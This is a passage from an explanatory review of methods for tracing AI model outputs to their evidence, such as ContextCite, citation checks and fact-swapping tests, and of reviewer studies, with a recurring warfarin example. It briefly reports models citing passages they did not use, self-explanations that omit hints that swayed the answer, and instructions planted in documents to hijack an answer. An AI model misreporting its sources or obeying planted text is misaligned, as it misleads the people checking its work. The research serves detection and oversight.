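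Testing every subset of the passages takes too much computation when there are many passages. Twenty passages have more than a million subsets, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes exact calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. Practical systems therefore test a sample of the subsets.

### ContextCite

ContextCite takes such a sample and fits a simple model to the results. Its steps are:

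1. Split the input into sentences.
2. Delete a random half or so of them, by giving each sentence an even chance of staying, and compute the probability *p* of the original answer. Repeat this 32 times or more.
3. Convert each probability to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a straight-line model better than a probability does.
4. Find one weight per sentence so that adding up the weights of the sentences that stayed comes as close as possible to the converted value, plus a constant. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises weights that aren't zero, so most end up at exactly zero.
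5. Use the weights as attribution scores.

In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 random deletions were enough to score 98 sentences. So few are enough because most answers rely on only a few sentences, and the number of runs needed depends mainly on how many those are, growing only very slowly with the length of the text. The researchers estimate that the runs take 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, but they can happen in parallel, and the same 32 can be used for every statement in the answer. A system could also wait to do the runs until a reviewer clicks on a sentence.

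On question answering and news summaries, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat leave-one-out scores, gradients, and similarity between the answer and each sentence. It can also identify text that the model misread and text that is malicious. When the researchers planted instructions in a document to hijack the model's answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A reviewer would want that text marked even though it doesn't support the answer.

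Random deletion also handles duplicates better, since it removes both copies in about a quarter of the runs. But a straight-line model can't represent a case where either copy is enough. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.80 if at least one copy is present and 0.02 if neither is. After the conversion in step 3, these become 1.39 and −3.89. Without the penalty, the best-fitting weight is 2.64 for each copy, half of the difference of 5.28. The fitted model then predicts that deleting one copy would reduce the answer's probability from 94% to 52%, when it would stay at 80%.

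So duplicates share the credit instead of losing it, and each gets a smaller score than it would alone. Yuan and colleagues found the same in their documents. When the passage that held the answer had no copy elsewhere, its average best rank in ContextCite's scores was 2.7. With a copy, that rank fell to 13.0 and the passage received about a third of its usual score, though the copies' combined score was about that of a single passage without copies. A system that marks the top three passages could easily miss every copy.

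Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe two other cases in which a relevant passage gets little credit. If the answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the age follows from the sentence before it, so deleting the source barely affects the age. If the model learned a fact in training, it can state that fact without the passage. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) confirms that scores vary with whether the model's weights also contain the information. The warfarin date can only come from the record, but a claim such as "warfarin raises the risk of bleeding" might get no mark even though that exact claim appears on page 12.

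### Faster and more accurate scores

Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computation these scores require. AttriBoT, by Liu and colleagues, estimates leave-one-out scores with three shortcuts. It reuses the calculations for text before the deleted passage, which saves about half the work without changing the result. It scores whole paragraphs first, then scores sentences only in the most important ones, for example in two paragraphs out of ten. It also uses a small model in place of a large one from the same family, since deletions tend to affect both similarly. Combined, the shortcuts can make scoring more than 300 times faster. However, the paragraph step can miss duplicated evidence. If the entry and the letter are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs may score near zero, and the software may discard them before scoring their sentences.

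Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose each deletion based on earlier results instead of at random, which takes up to 30% fewer runs. Their method needs only the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it also works with a commercial model whose internals are hidden, if the company returns those probabilities.

Using attention weights saves more computation. A language model already computes these numbers, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. Averaging them gives good scores for some models and poor ones for others, partly because many heads do something unrelated to finding information. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore use deletions to learn how much to rely on each head. Their method,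 AT2, needs about 64,000 runs of the model for training, then takes less than half the time of one run for each answer. Making 32 deletions for every answer would take as much computation as AT2 after about 2,000 answers. AT2's scores were about as good as those from many deletions, and consistently better than gradient scores.

None of these shortcuts comes with a guarantee of accuracy. Liaw and colleagues offer one for leave-one-out scores, assuming the model is "stable", which roughly means that the joint effects of many tokens fade quickly as the combinations get larger. Their algorithm weakens many tokens at once, each by a random amount, and uses the results to estimate the effect of deleting each one alone. It tests the tokens with the most uncertain estimates directly. The number of runs depends on the acceptable error, not the length of the text. However, each run takes more computation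 than an ordinary one, and the experiments used a small model with a billion parameters. The guarantee also doesn't help with the discharge letter, because the true leave-one-out scores of both copies are close to zero and a more accurate estimate would only confirm that.

It is still unclear which method is best for long inputs, where reviewers most need help. *TracLLM* (2025) found that at least one other method outperformed ContextCite at tracing an answer through a long context.

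### Searching after the answer

A system can instead search for passages that match the finished answer, regardless of how the model reached it. It splits the answer into sentences and uses each one as a search query. An embedding model turns each query and passage into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The system then marks the passage whose list is closest to the query's.

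This method takes little compute, because the 200 paragraphs of the hospital record need processing only once, after which each sentence of the summary takes one quick comparison. It works for any model, and would work equally well for a summary that a doctor wrote. Duplicates don't cause problems, because a second copy does not lower the similarity of the first. If the system shows the five best matches instead of one, they may well include the restart of 9 March, since it concerns the same drug and the same week.

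Text that is similar to a sentence doesn't necessarily support it. "Do not stop warfarin" shares its topic and most of its words with "Stop warfarin", so it can rank very high. Searching for exact figures can also produce false matches, because a number such as "41%" can appear throughout a report with different meanings. When Yuan and colleagues accepted every passage that contained a key figure or phrase from the original, they found 88% of the pages with copies, but only a quarter of the pages they accepted were correct. A search also always returns a best match, even if nothing in the record supports the sentence, so the system needs a minimum score below which it marks nothing.

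Many systems add a second language model that reads the best matches and rejects those that don't support the sentence. This removes many bad marks, but it can hide the cause of an error. If the first model misread the medication list that has warfarin under "continue" and wrote "warfarin was stopped", the second model will correctly reject the list as support and leave it unmarked. The surgeon then never sees the line that would have explained the mistake, which ablation would identify directly.

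A search also doesn't show whether the system used the text it finds, which is why Wallat and colleagues object to it. ContextCite matched or beat other methods, including similarity scores, at predicting how deleting parts of the input would change the output.

The two approaches work well together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to find the sentences that had most influenced an answer, then showed only those sentences to the same model and asked whether the answer was correct. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, the model detected its own errors much better than when it was given the entire input again. A reviewer could use the same test, because an answer is probably wrong if the sentences that most influenced it don't support it.

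### Citations and quotations that the model writes

A chatbot that puts "[2]" after a sentence usually generates the number as part of its answer. The software numbers the documents before the model reads them. Developers either train the model to cite or instruct it to, often with a few examples. A program then finds the numbers in the answer and turns them into links. This method adds only a few tokens and needs no access to the model's internals, which helps explain why it is so common.

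The model predicts the citation number just as it predicts any other word. Nothing forces the number to match the document that the sentence came from. With eight documents, the model can still write "[9]". A program can easily catch a citation to a nonexistent document, but not a citation to the wrong one. Better training helps. *C²-Cite* (2026), which trains models to cite, reports that citation quality fell by 25.6% and answer correctness by 21.7% when the researchers removed a component that ties citations to the meaning of the surrounding context.

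Training also affects how many citations the reviewer has to check. On the same set of questions, Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini cited an average of 5.1 passages per question, while models that the benchmark's creators had trained for the task cited between 1.5 and 2. The usual scoring rule rewarded models for citing every passage that repeated a fact and penalised them for citing only one, even when one was enough. Training a model to score well under that rule would therefore give reviewers more citations to check than they need.

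A word-for-word quotation allows a stronger check, because a program can search the record for the exact string. If the string isn't there, the program can drop the quotation or ask for another. The comparison has to tolerate differences in line breaks, hyphens and spacing, especially in scanned documents. Looser matching is risky, because a program that accepts one wrong character in ten would accept "INR was 3.6" as a match for "INR was 2.6", and that difference could decide whether the surgeon operates.

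A quotation that matches the input exactly may still appear there more than once. "Stop warfarin" could be in the entry of 3 March and in one from the previous year, and a program that links to the first match would show the surgeon the entry for the wrong operation. The model should give the page or entry along with the quotation, or quote enough text to make the match unique.

A simpler design avoids the string search. The software numbers every sentence in the record, the model cites a sentence number, and the software copies that sentence into the display. A developer can then guarantee that the link leads to a real sentence and that the quotation is exact, because the model never writes it. Neither design can guarantee that the sentence supports the claim or that the model used it. For example, the model could cite sentence 211 instead of 212, and the reviewer would see an exact quotation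 of the wrong sentence.

### Placeholders that a program fills in

MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* describes SymGen, an MIT system that applies the same idea to the answer itself. The user supplies a table of data, such as the statistics of a basketball game. The researchers instruct the model to write the name of a table cell wherever it would otherwise write a fact from the table. Instead of "Portland Trailblazers", for example, the model writes the name of the cell that contains those words. A rule-based program then replaces each cell name with the cell's contents.

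For the surgeon, the model might write "On [row 8, date] the INR was [row 8, INR]", and the program would turn this into "On 8 March the INR was 2.6." Both values are highlighted, and hovering over one shows the cell it came from. The words between them are not highlighted, so the reader can tell that the model wrote them and that they need checking.

Because the program copies the values, the model can't mistype them, and their source is certain. This applies only to the copied text. If the summary says that the INR "fell to 2.6", the number comes from the table, but the model added "fell", which depends on an earlier row that isn't highlighted.

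In the researchers' user study, people checked answers about 20% faster with SymGen than with standard methods, and most participants said it made checking easier. The gain is useful but modest, and speed alone doesn't show that people checked carefully, because someone who trusted the highlights and skipped the cells would also finish sooner.

The model can still name the wrong cell. If it took the INR from row 7, the summary might read "On 8 March the INR was 3.4", when that value is from the day before. MIT EECS acknowledges that a person checking the text might not notice this kind of error. SymGen is also limited to tables, while the warfarin entries are free text. The researchers were working on extending it to other kinds of data and planned to test it with doctors on clinical summaries.

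### Coordinates and drawing tools

Many models that read images produce only text, so they have to mark a region as text. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that can give boxes around objects. It resizes the image, cuts it into small squares and turns each group of four into one visual token covering 28 by 28 pixels. A language model reads these tokens along with the question and writes its answer one text token at a time.

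A model can mark part of an image by writing four numbers in its answer, such as "412, 300, 448, 336" for the left, top, right and bottom edges of a nodule. Ordinary software then reads the numbers and draws the rectangle. If the software shrank a 2,240-pixel-wide X-ray to 1,120 pixels before the model saw it, and the model's numbers refer to the smaller copy, the software must double them before drawing the rectangle on the original.

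Coordinates take very little computation to produce, but they are as easy to get wrong as a citation number. If the model writes 142 and 178 instead of 412 and 448, the box moves 270 pixels to the left and looks just as neat. A program can check that a box lies inside the image, but it has no equivalent of a string search to check that the nodule is inside the box. Yuan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL, an open model released in 2025, to draw boxes around its evidence on document pages. Of the 99 boxes that their software could read, only 18% overlapped the relevant fact at all. They caution against applying this result to commercial products, and newer models may well do better, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that a model that answers correctly can also mark its evidence correctly.

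Some recent systems let the model choose what the mark looks like. *Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, MIRROR. The model first answers a question about an image, then identifies anything in its answer that it should check. It sends another program a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the thing to find and the kind of mark to draw, such as a red point. The program locates the thing, draws the mark and returns the new image. The model uses the marked image to revise its answer, then either requests another mark or stops.

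These marks are meant to help the model, and they seem to do so. On a test of whether models misdescribe images, the full system scored 82.0, compared with 68.7 for the original model and 68.2 for a version trained without the loop. The software could easily show the same marked images to a reviewer, but if the drawing program puts the point on the wrong object, the reviewer and the model will both get the same misplaced mark.

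The way the researchers built the training examples also affects what a reviewer can infer from the model's comments. One model played a student who made mistakes and a teacher who corrected them. Another rewrote the corrections as first-person remarks that begin with phrases like "Upon closer inspection". For many images, the researchers took the terms to mark from these remarks, so the remark came before the red point. Seeing the two together therefore doesn't show that the point prompted the correction.

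The form of the mark can affect the model as well as the reader. In *CURV*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer chart questions step by step, and after each step returned the chart with the relevant part highlighted, boxed or cropped. On the easiest questions, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 69.9 with highlights, 63.3 with boxes and 62.1 with crops, compared with 54.2 before training. A crop of a single bar can leave out the axis that gives its height, which would also be a problem for a person who sees only the crop.

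## Computational tests of whether the marked input was used

Software can test without a reviewer whether a system used the marked input, by changing the input and measuring the effect on the output. The most common tests delete either the marked part or everything else.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of texts in which people had marked the evidence, define the two scores as follows:

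comprehensiveness = p(answer given everything) − p(answer given everything except the marked part)

sufficiency = p(answer given everything) − p(answer given only the marked part)

Suppose a model gives "warfarin was stopped on 3 March" a probability of 0.90 when it reads the whole record, 0.35 when software removes the marked entry, and 0.85 when it reads only that entry. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, so the sentence became much less likely without the entry. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the entry alone was almost enough. A good mark therefore has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. These opposite directions are confusing, and *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both.

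A negative comprehensiveness score means that removing the marked part made the answer more likely, which would be odd if that part were the reason for the answer. The two scores are most informative together.

| | Sufficiency near 0 | Sufficiency high |
|---|---|---|
| **Comprehensiveness high** | The model needed the marked part, and little else | The model needed the marked part and something unmarked |
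| **Comprehensiveness near 0** | The marked part is enough, but so is the rest of the input or the model's memory | The model relied on something unmarked |

If the discharge letter repeats the date, a mark on the 3 March entry alone falls in the lower left cell. A fact that the model learned in training falls there too. Running the model on an empty record separates the two cases, because the model would be unlikely to give the correct warfarin date but could still name the capital of Germany.

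Even perfect scores wouldn't reveal the restart of 9 March, because both tests start from the sentence that the model wrote.

The scores also need a baseline. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words in each text by importance, deleted between 1% and 50% of them in that order, and averaged the results. On one dataset, where the texts averaged only 16 tokens, ranking words by the model's gradients gave a comprehensiveness of 0.180. A random ranking gave 0.081, so using gradients added only 0.099. LIME, which, like ContextCite, fits a simple model to the effects of many random deletions, scored 0.437.

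On articles about clinical trials, words with high attention weights matched the experts' marks far better than words selected by LIME (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect), but deleting them hardly changed the model's confidence (a comprehensiveness of −0.002). The model was poor at this task and may not have used any of the evidence well, but the result shows that agreement with human marks is weak evidence that the model used the marked words.

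### The objection to deleting text

Deleting part of an input can produce something unlike anything the model saw in training. The answer may then become less likely because the input is unfamiliar, rather than because evidence is missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a classifier that learns whether single words are positive or negative. To test a word, software replaces it with a blank marker that never appeared in training. Every score then depends on how the classifier treats the marker, which depends heavily on the random numbers it started with. The score therefore partly reflects chance, although people expect it to reflect what the classifier learned.

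One response is to train the model on such inputs. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text with only 5% to 50% of its tokens left. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and the models became much more robust to deletions. *F-Fidelity* (2024) instead fine-tunes an existing classifier on randomly masked inputs, and argues that this largely preserves the classifier's overall decisions. A hospital that buys access to a commercial model usually can't do either. Other researchers train a separate model just for the tests, but Hase and colleagues point out that it may not behave like the model people use.

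Vendors can also cheat on these tests because masked inputs are unfamiliar to the model. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates ways to optimise scores such as sufficiency directly, so a good score isn't conclusive if the vendor knew which test to expect.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further, calling tests of this kind unreliable for language models because these models can ignore the input and answer from what they already know. They may still predict a text's sentiment after every word that expresses it is removed. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) found that some models leaned so heavily towards certain labels that masking the entire input didn't change their predictions. For one model and dataset, masking random words changed 0.33% of predictions before fine-tuning on the task and 27% afterwards.

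These findings make it hard to rank marking methods by their scores, since every method will score poorly on a model that doesn't use its input. They are less of a problem when testing a single mark. If the answer stays the same without the marked passage, the test still shows that the passage wasn't needed to produce it. The objection about strange inputs also seems weaker for hospital records, because a record missing one paragraph still looks like a record, while one missing scattered words looks much less natural.

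No marking method will pass these tests on every input, so Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that judging faithfulness as all or nothing is unproductive. Knowing how often marks fail, and on what kinds of input, is more useful.

### Citation precision and recall

Developers who evaluate citations usually report precision and recall. Wallat and colleagues describe precision as the share of citations that are correct, and recall as the share of statements that have correct citations. Suppose a summary has 10 sentences and 12 citations. If 9 citations lead to passages that support their sentences, precision is 9/12, or 75%. If 7 sentences are adequately supported by their citations, recall is 7/10, or 70%. Developers usually check the citations with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which predicts whether one text follows from another.

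Citation precision and recall measure whether the cited passages support the answer, not whether the model used them. If a model answers from memory and a search engine then adds citations to passages that agree, both scores can be 100% even though the model never saw the passages.

High precision can also come from citations that nobody needs. Wallat and colleagues give an example in which someone asks how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer has five citations, all attached to the word "novel" or the title, and none to "three months", the answer to the question. The missing citation would lower recall only if the evaluators treated the three months as a separate statement.

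The meanings of these terms vary between papers, so readers have to check what each paper measured. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports a "faithfulness" of 0.581 for a small research agent, but this score only measures whether the cited papers supported the claims, as judged by an NLI model. The agent's recall of 0.396 is a separate measure, the share of expected papers that it cited.

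Recent models do not even reliably cite sources that support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests agents on unsolved biomedical questions, audited citations from models such as GLM-5.1. According to an AI judge, 13.0% of 4,545 citations to publications led to the wrong paper, as did 20.3% of 231 citations to trial registries. Answers with a wrong-paper citation met the benchmark's requirement for grounded reasoning about as often as other answers did, so these errors did not help identify poorly grounded answers.

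### Planting words in other passages

Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents, used the passages it cited. The model answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a few words from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", into another passage and ran the model again. If the model had chosen its citation based on meaning, the citation should not have changed when these words were added.

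When the new answer repeated the statement, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if the passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% if it was random. These figures make post-rationalization look very common, but the experiment covered only one model and had no control without planted words.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with such a control. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and three search agents that other researchers had built from it by rewarding correct answers. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

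For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, the planted words moved the citation in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, the dataset that Wallat and colleagues used. The rates on three other datasets were 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9%. Two of the agents did about as well as the original model, and the third did slightly worse. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more, so training may have had a smaller effect, but rewarding correct answers didn't make citations much more faithful.

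The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. When any citation to the altered passage counted, the citation rate was 79% to 90%. Without the planted words it was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model had cited. When they counted only citations attached to the same claim, the effect of the planted words was 11 to 20 percentage points.

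Even when the citation moves, the model may well have learned about Ledger's role from the article both times, rather than answering from memory, and then matched words to decide what to cite. The planting test shows that word overlap can determine the citation, so the citation is weak evidence of where the answer came from, and finding the actual source takes a different test.

### Swapping facts

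In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took answers that shared a number, usually a date, with their passages. They replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that gives the false number must have read it in the passages, while one that repeats the original must have remembered it.

The test covered six open models, each given 800 questions with Wikipedia passages. Among answers that gave either the value from the model's memory or the one in the passage, the share from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, to 13.3% for the one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

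These rates depend on how believable the false date is. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate was 8.5% when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model that used the original passage might still not repeat a false date of 1850 for an office someone held in 2010, so the test partly measures resistance to implausible claims. In about a quarter of cases, the same model gave the false date but added that the source seemed wrong. Such tests will be harder to interpret when models detect tampering.

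An early version of the experiment changed dates in the passages but not in their titles, so the titles still gave models the right answer. This roughly doubled the measured rates.

Abbas and colleagues then tried to identify the remembered claims without swapping anything. They scored each method from 0.5, no better than chance, to 1, a perfect ranking:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| NLI model that checks for support | About 0.5 on every model |
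| ContextCite, with 64 random deletions per claim | 0.51 (one model) |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages | 0.79 on average |

They explain the failure of the support check by saying that a model that answers from memory will pick a citation that agrees with its answer. That would be true of ordinary passages, where even a perfect check would find nothing wrong. But the passages in this experiment contained the false dates, so a competent checker should have detected that they contradicted the remembered answers. The result therefore also shows that the NLI models were bad at comparing dates.

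The best method still wasn't accurate enough to use. It mostly detected whether the model could produce the fact without the passages, which doesn't show that the model answered from memory. One model could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passage for 191 of those. At best, 45% of the flagged claims came from memory, so most warnings would have been false alarms.

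The models in this study date from 2024. None are commercial, because the detection methods need probabilities that companies often don't release. The swap needs only the model's answers, so anyone could try it on a newer system. A hospital could change "3 March" to "4 March" in one place at a time and see which change appears in the summary. Since no model could have learned the patient's date in training, this would show which copy the model had used.

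*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't show whether a model used a document, because it can write identical text from memory. The paper uses activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another, to find the components that control citation. Adjusting these components can add missing citations or remove spurious ones. The method is promising for researchers with access to a model's internals, but finding what triggers a citation doesn't establish where the answer came from.

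### Swapping the law

A model's legal verdict should depend on the law it names. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models from 2025. They kept the facts of each case the same but asked about a different legal authority, for example the ban on torture instead of the right to private life. When told to name the authority they relied on, the models named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of answers. Changing the authority altered the verdict in 30.0% to 76.7% of human-rights and US Supreme Court cases, and in 43.3% to 50.0% of questions about contracts.

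A verdict that stays the same isn't necessarily a fault, since one set of facts can violate two laws or neither. The most striking figure, 0% to 21.7% on questions about US precedents, is also the hardest to interpret, because the researchers replaced only the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding description intact. A careful lawyer might also give the same answer. On one set of human-rights cases, rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 14% to 23% of verdicts, so some of the changes were probably noise. The exact rates are uncertain, with about 30 cases per comparison, but naming the right law was clearly a poor guide to what determined the verdict.

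### Scrambling the weights behind a heat map

A heat map can look convincing just because it traces the outlines in a picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and redrew the map at each step. This destroys what the classifier learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation, a method that makes gradient maps look sharper, produced much the same outlines after the upper layers had become random.

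This randomisation test can rule a method out, but passing it shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. The red region may still not be the one that mattered.

A map may pass and still be unaffected by part of the input. *That's the Wrong Lung!* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2022) examined GLoRIA, a model that highlights the part of a chest X-ray that a sentence describes. Its maps matched the correct regions reasonably well, scoring 69 where random maps would score 50. The researchers then swapped "left" and "right" in the sentences, which should have moved the maps to the other lung, but the score hardly changed. It also stayed almost the same when they used sentences from other patients' reports. The model seems to have highlighted whatever stood out in the image, largely regardless of the sentence. A radiologist rated the maps 1.7 out of 5 for how intuitive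 they were.

The researchers also trained a version of the model on X-rays paired with random sentences, which is closer to the scrambling test because it changes what the model learns. That version scored 39, while the same model trained on correct pairs scored 56. Training on real pairs therefore did affect the maps, even though changing the words given to a finished model hardly did. Anyone with an X-ray and its report can test for the problem with left and right, which scrambling alone could easily have missed.

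### Models that name their own important inputs

A model's explanation can also state which inputs influenced its output, and researchers can check the claim by changing those inputs. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts an item into the input and records whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the item. A faithful explanation should mention the item if and only if it changed the decision. The usual score is the correlation between influence and mention across many cases. Suppose 30 of 100 insertions change the decision, and the explanations mention 24 of those and 14 of the other 70. The correlation is 0.57. Explanations that mentioned every insertion would include all 30 but get no credit, because they wouldn't distinguish those 30 from the other 70.

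Recent models' explanations often omit what influenced their answers. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) added hints to questions and checked whether the explanations mentioned the hints that affected the answers. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.225 and Gemma-4-12B scored 0.120, where 1 is perfect. A method that relied only on prompting lowered the scores to 0.019 and zero, respectively.

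Removing the hint whenever the explanation left it out worked much better. The score then automatically becomes 1, because the model can't be influenced by a hint it no longer sees. A separate measure of whether explanations name the real causes also rose, from 0.274 to 0.873 for Qwen and from 0.335 to 0.924 for Gemma. However, this method could be dangerous for a hospital summary. If the model failed to mention the 9 March entry, the software would delete the entry and ask again. The marks would then be more faithful, but the model could no longer report the restart.

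Models may also name inputs that only seem important. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) compared the features that models reported using with the effect of removing each one. The reported features followed the statistical patterns in the data more closely than the measured effects did, which suggests that models often name what is obvious in the data instead of what drives their answers. For example, a model could name blood pressure because doctors usually consider it, even if its answer depended on age.

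Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result with a different test. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease, along with an explanation. Other models then predicted the decision for a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

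gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were more useful than those from another model that had made the same decision, even when the other model was stronger, which suggests that a model has some privileged knowledge of its own decisions.

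However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of steering into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it intervened. The removal study also got worse results on the same measure: −8% for Qwen and −19% for Gemma before removal, though Qwen's result was compatible with zero. Self-reports can evidently help on some tasks and models and mislead on others, so developers would need to test them on the task in question.

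### Does a reviewer need faithful marks?

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether the marked passage supports the output matters more than whether the model used it. This fits a surgeon with one sentence to check, because the doctor's order of 3 March proves the sentence however the model arrived at it. A mark that faithfully showed what the model used could even be worse for her. If the model took the date from a physiotherapist's passing remark, the mark would lead her to that remark, when she would much rather see the doctor's order.

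This argument is weaker when the record contains conflicting evidence. If doctors stopped and restarted the drug several times, a model that chooses its answer first can find a line to support it, whichever answer it chose. The surgeon then learns much less from a line that agrees with the answer. Wallat and colleagues make a related point about medicine and law, where documents can be so complex that readers struggle to judge whether they support an answer and may need to know how the model reached it.

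Whether the model used the marked input matters more to the hospital, which must also judge how the system will handle future records. Suppose the model always marks doctors' orders but copies its dates from discharge letters. The orders and letters give the same dates in all 200 records that the hospital tests, so the marked order always supports the date in the summary. Then one ward starts putting the date of dictation at the top of its letters, and the summaries for that ward begin to give wrong dates. Testers could have foreseen this problem by altering the dates in the letters and seeing whether the summaries changed, but not by checking only whether the marked orders supported the summaries.

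Supporting marks would still let surgeons catch these errors if they clicked, because the marked order would no longer match the sentence. But a hospital that had seen 200 perfect results might reasonably have told them to check only one summary in twenty. The hospital could also measure the error rate without testing whether the marked input was used, which works well as long as new records resemble the ones it tested.

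The hospital can test what the model relies on before any surgeon sees the system, and then show surgeons the passages that best support each sentence. To run the test, it could alter dates in copies of old records and check whether the summaries change. It should also alter unmarked entries, because surgeons can't learn from the marks which entries the model ignores. If deleting restarts like the one on 9 March never changes a summary, the model isn't using them.

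## Experiments with marked text and citations

A hospital might add evidence marks to its summaries to help surgeons catch more of the wrong ones, but few experiments measure whether such marks have that effect. Many measure how much people say they trust the system or how often they accept its outputs, and both can rise while reviewers get worse at finding errors.

Suppose a surgeon reviews ten summaries, two of which are wrong, and accepts eight. Her acceptance rate of 80% matches the share of correct summaries, but she may have rejected either the two wrong summaries or two good ones. The detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects, is 100% in the first case and zero in the second. Overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts, so it is 30% for a reviewer who detects 70% of errors. Trust, which people report on a questionnaire, is less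 informative about errors than either rate, because someone who distrusts a summary may still use it if rewriting it would take an hour.

### Passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, measured how well people detect errors by planting some in a set of answers. They recruited 162 people online and asked each to check 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three popular science articles about threatened animals. For each article, the answers gave the study's location, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

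The AI was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. It made no mistakes on these articles, so the researchers had it write a second set of answers that were plausible but wrong. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the correct location was Scotland and the wrong answer was Alberta, Canada. The correct main finding was that leaving carrion out for predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

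The participants formed three groups of 54, each with a different kind of help. The first group could open and search the full article. The second saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to BM25, a standard search formula that compares words. The third saw only an explanation of the answer written by GPT-OSS-20B.

| | Full article | Three passages | Written explanation |
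|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Confidence in own judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Passages cut review time by 28%, compared with about 20% for SymGen's highlighted table values. Explanations cut it by 45%. But these averages include only correct judgements, so they leave out the time people took to accept an error.

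Since 70% of the answers were right, a perfect reviewer would have accepted about 70%. People shown explanations accepted far more than that, and people shown passages accepted slightly fewer. All three groups were about equally confident despite these differences.

### Why overall accuracy looked similar

The differences between the three accuracy figures are small enough that they could be due to chance (p = 0.08, where researchers usually require less than 0.05). Yet people with explanations caught far fewer errors than either of the other groups, and that difference was statistically significant. Irons and colleagues show the detection rates only in a chart, but the averages are enough to estimate them.

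Call the share of right answers that people accept *r* and the share of wrong answers that they accept *w*. Then:

acceptance = 0.7*r* + 0.3*w*

accuracy = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*)

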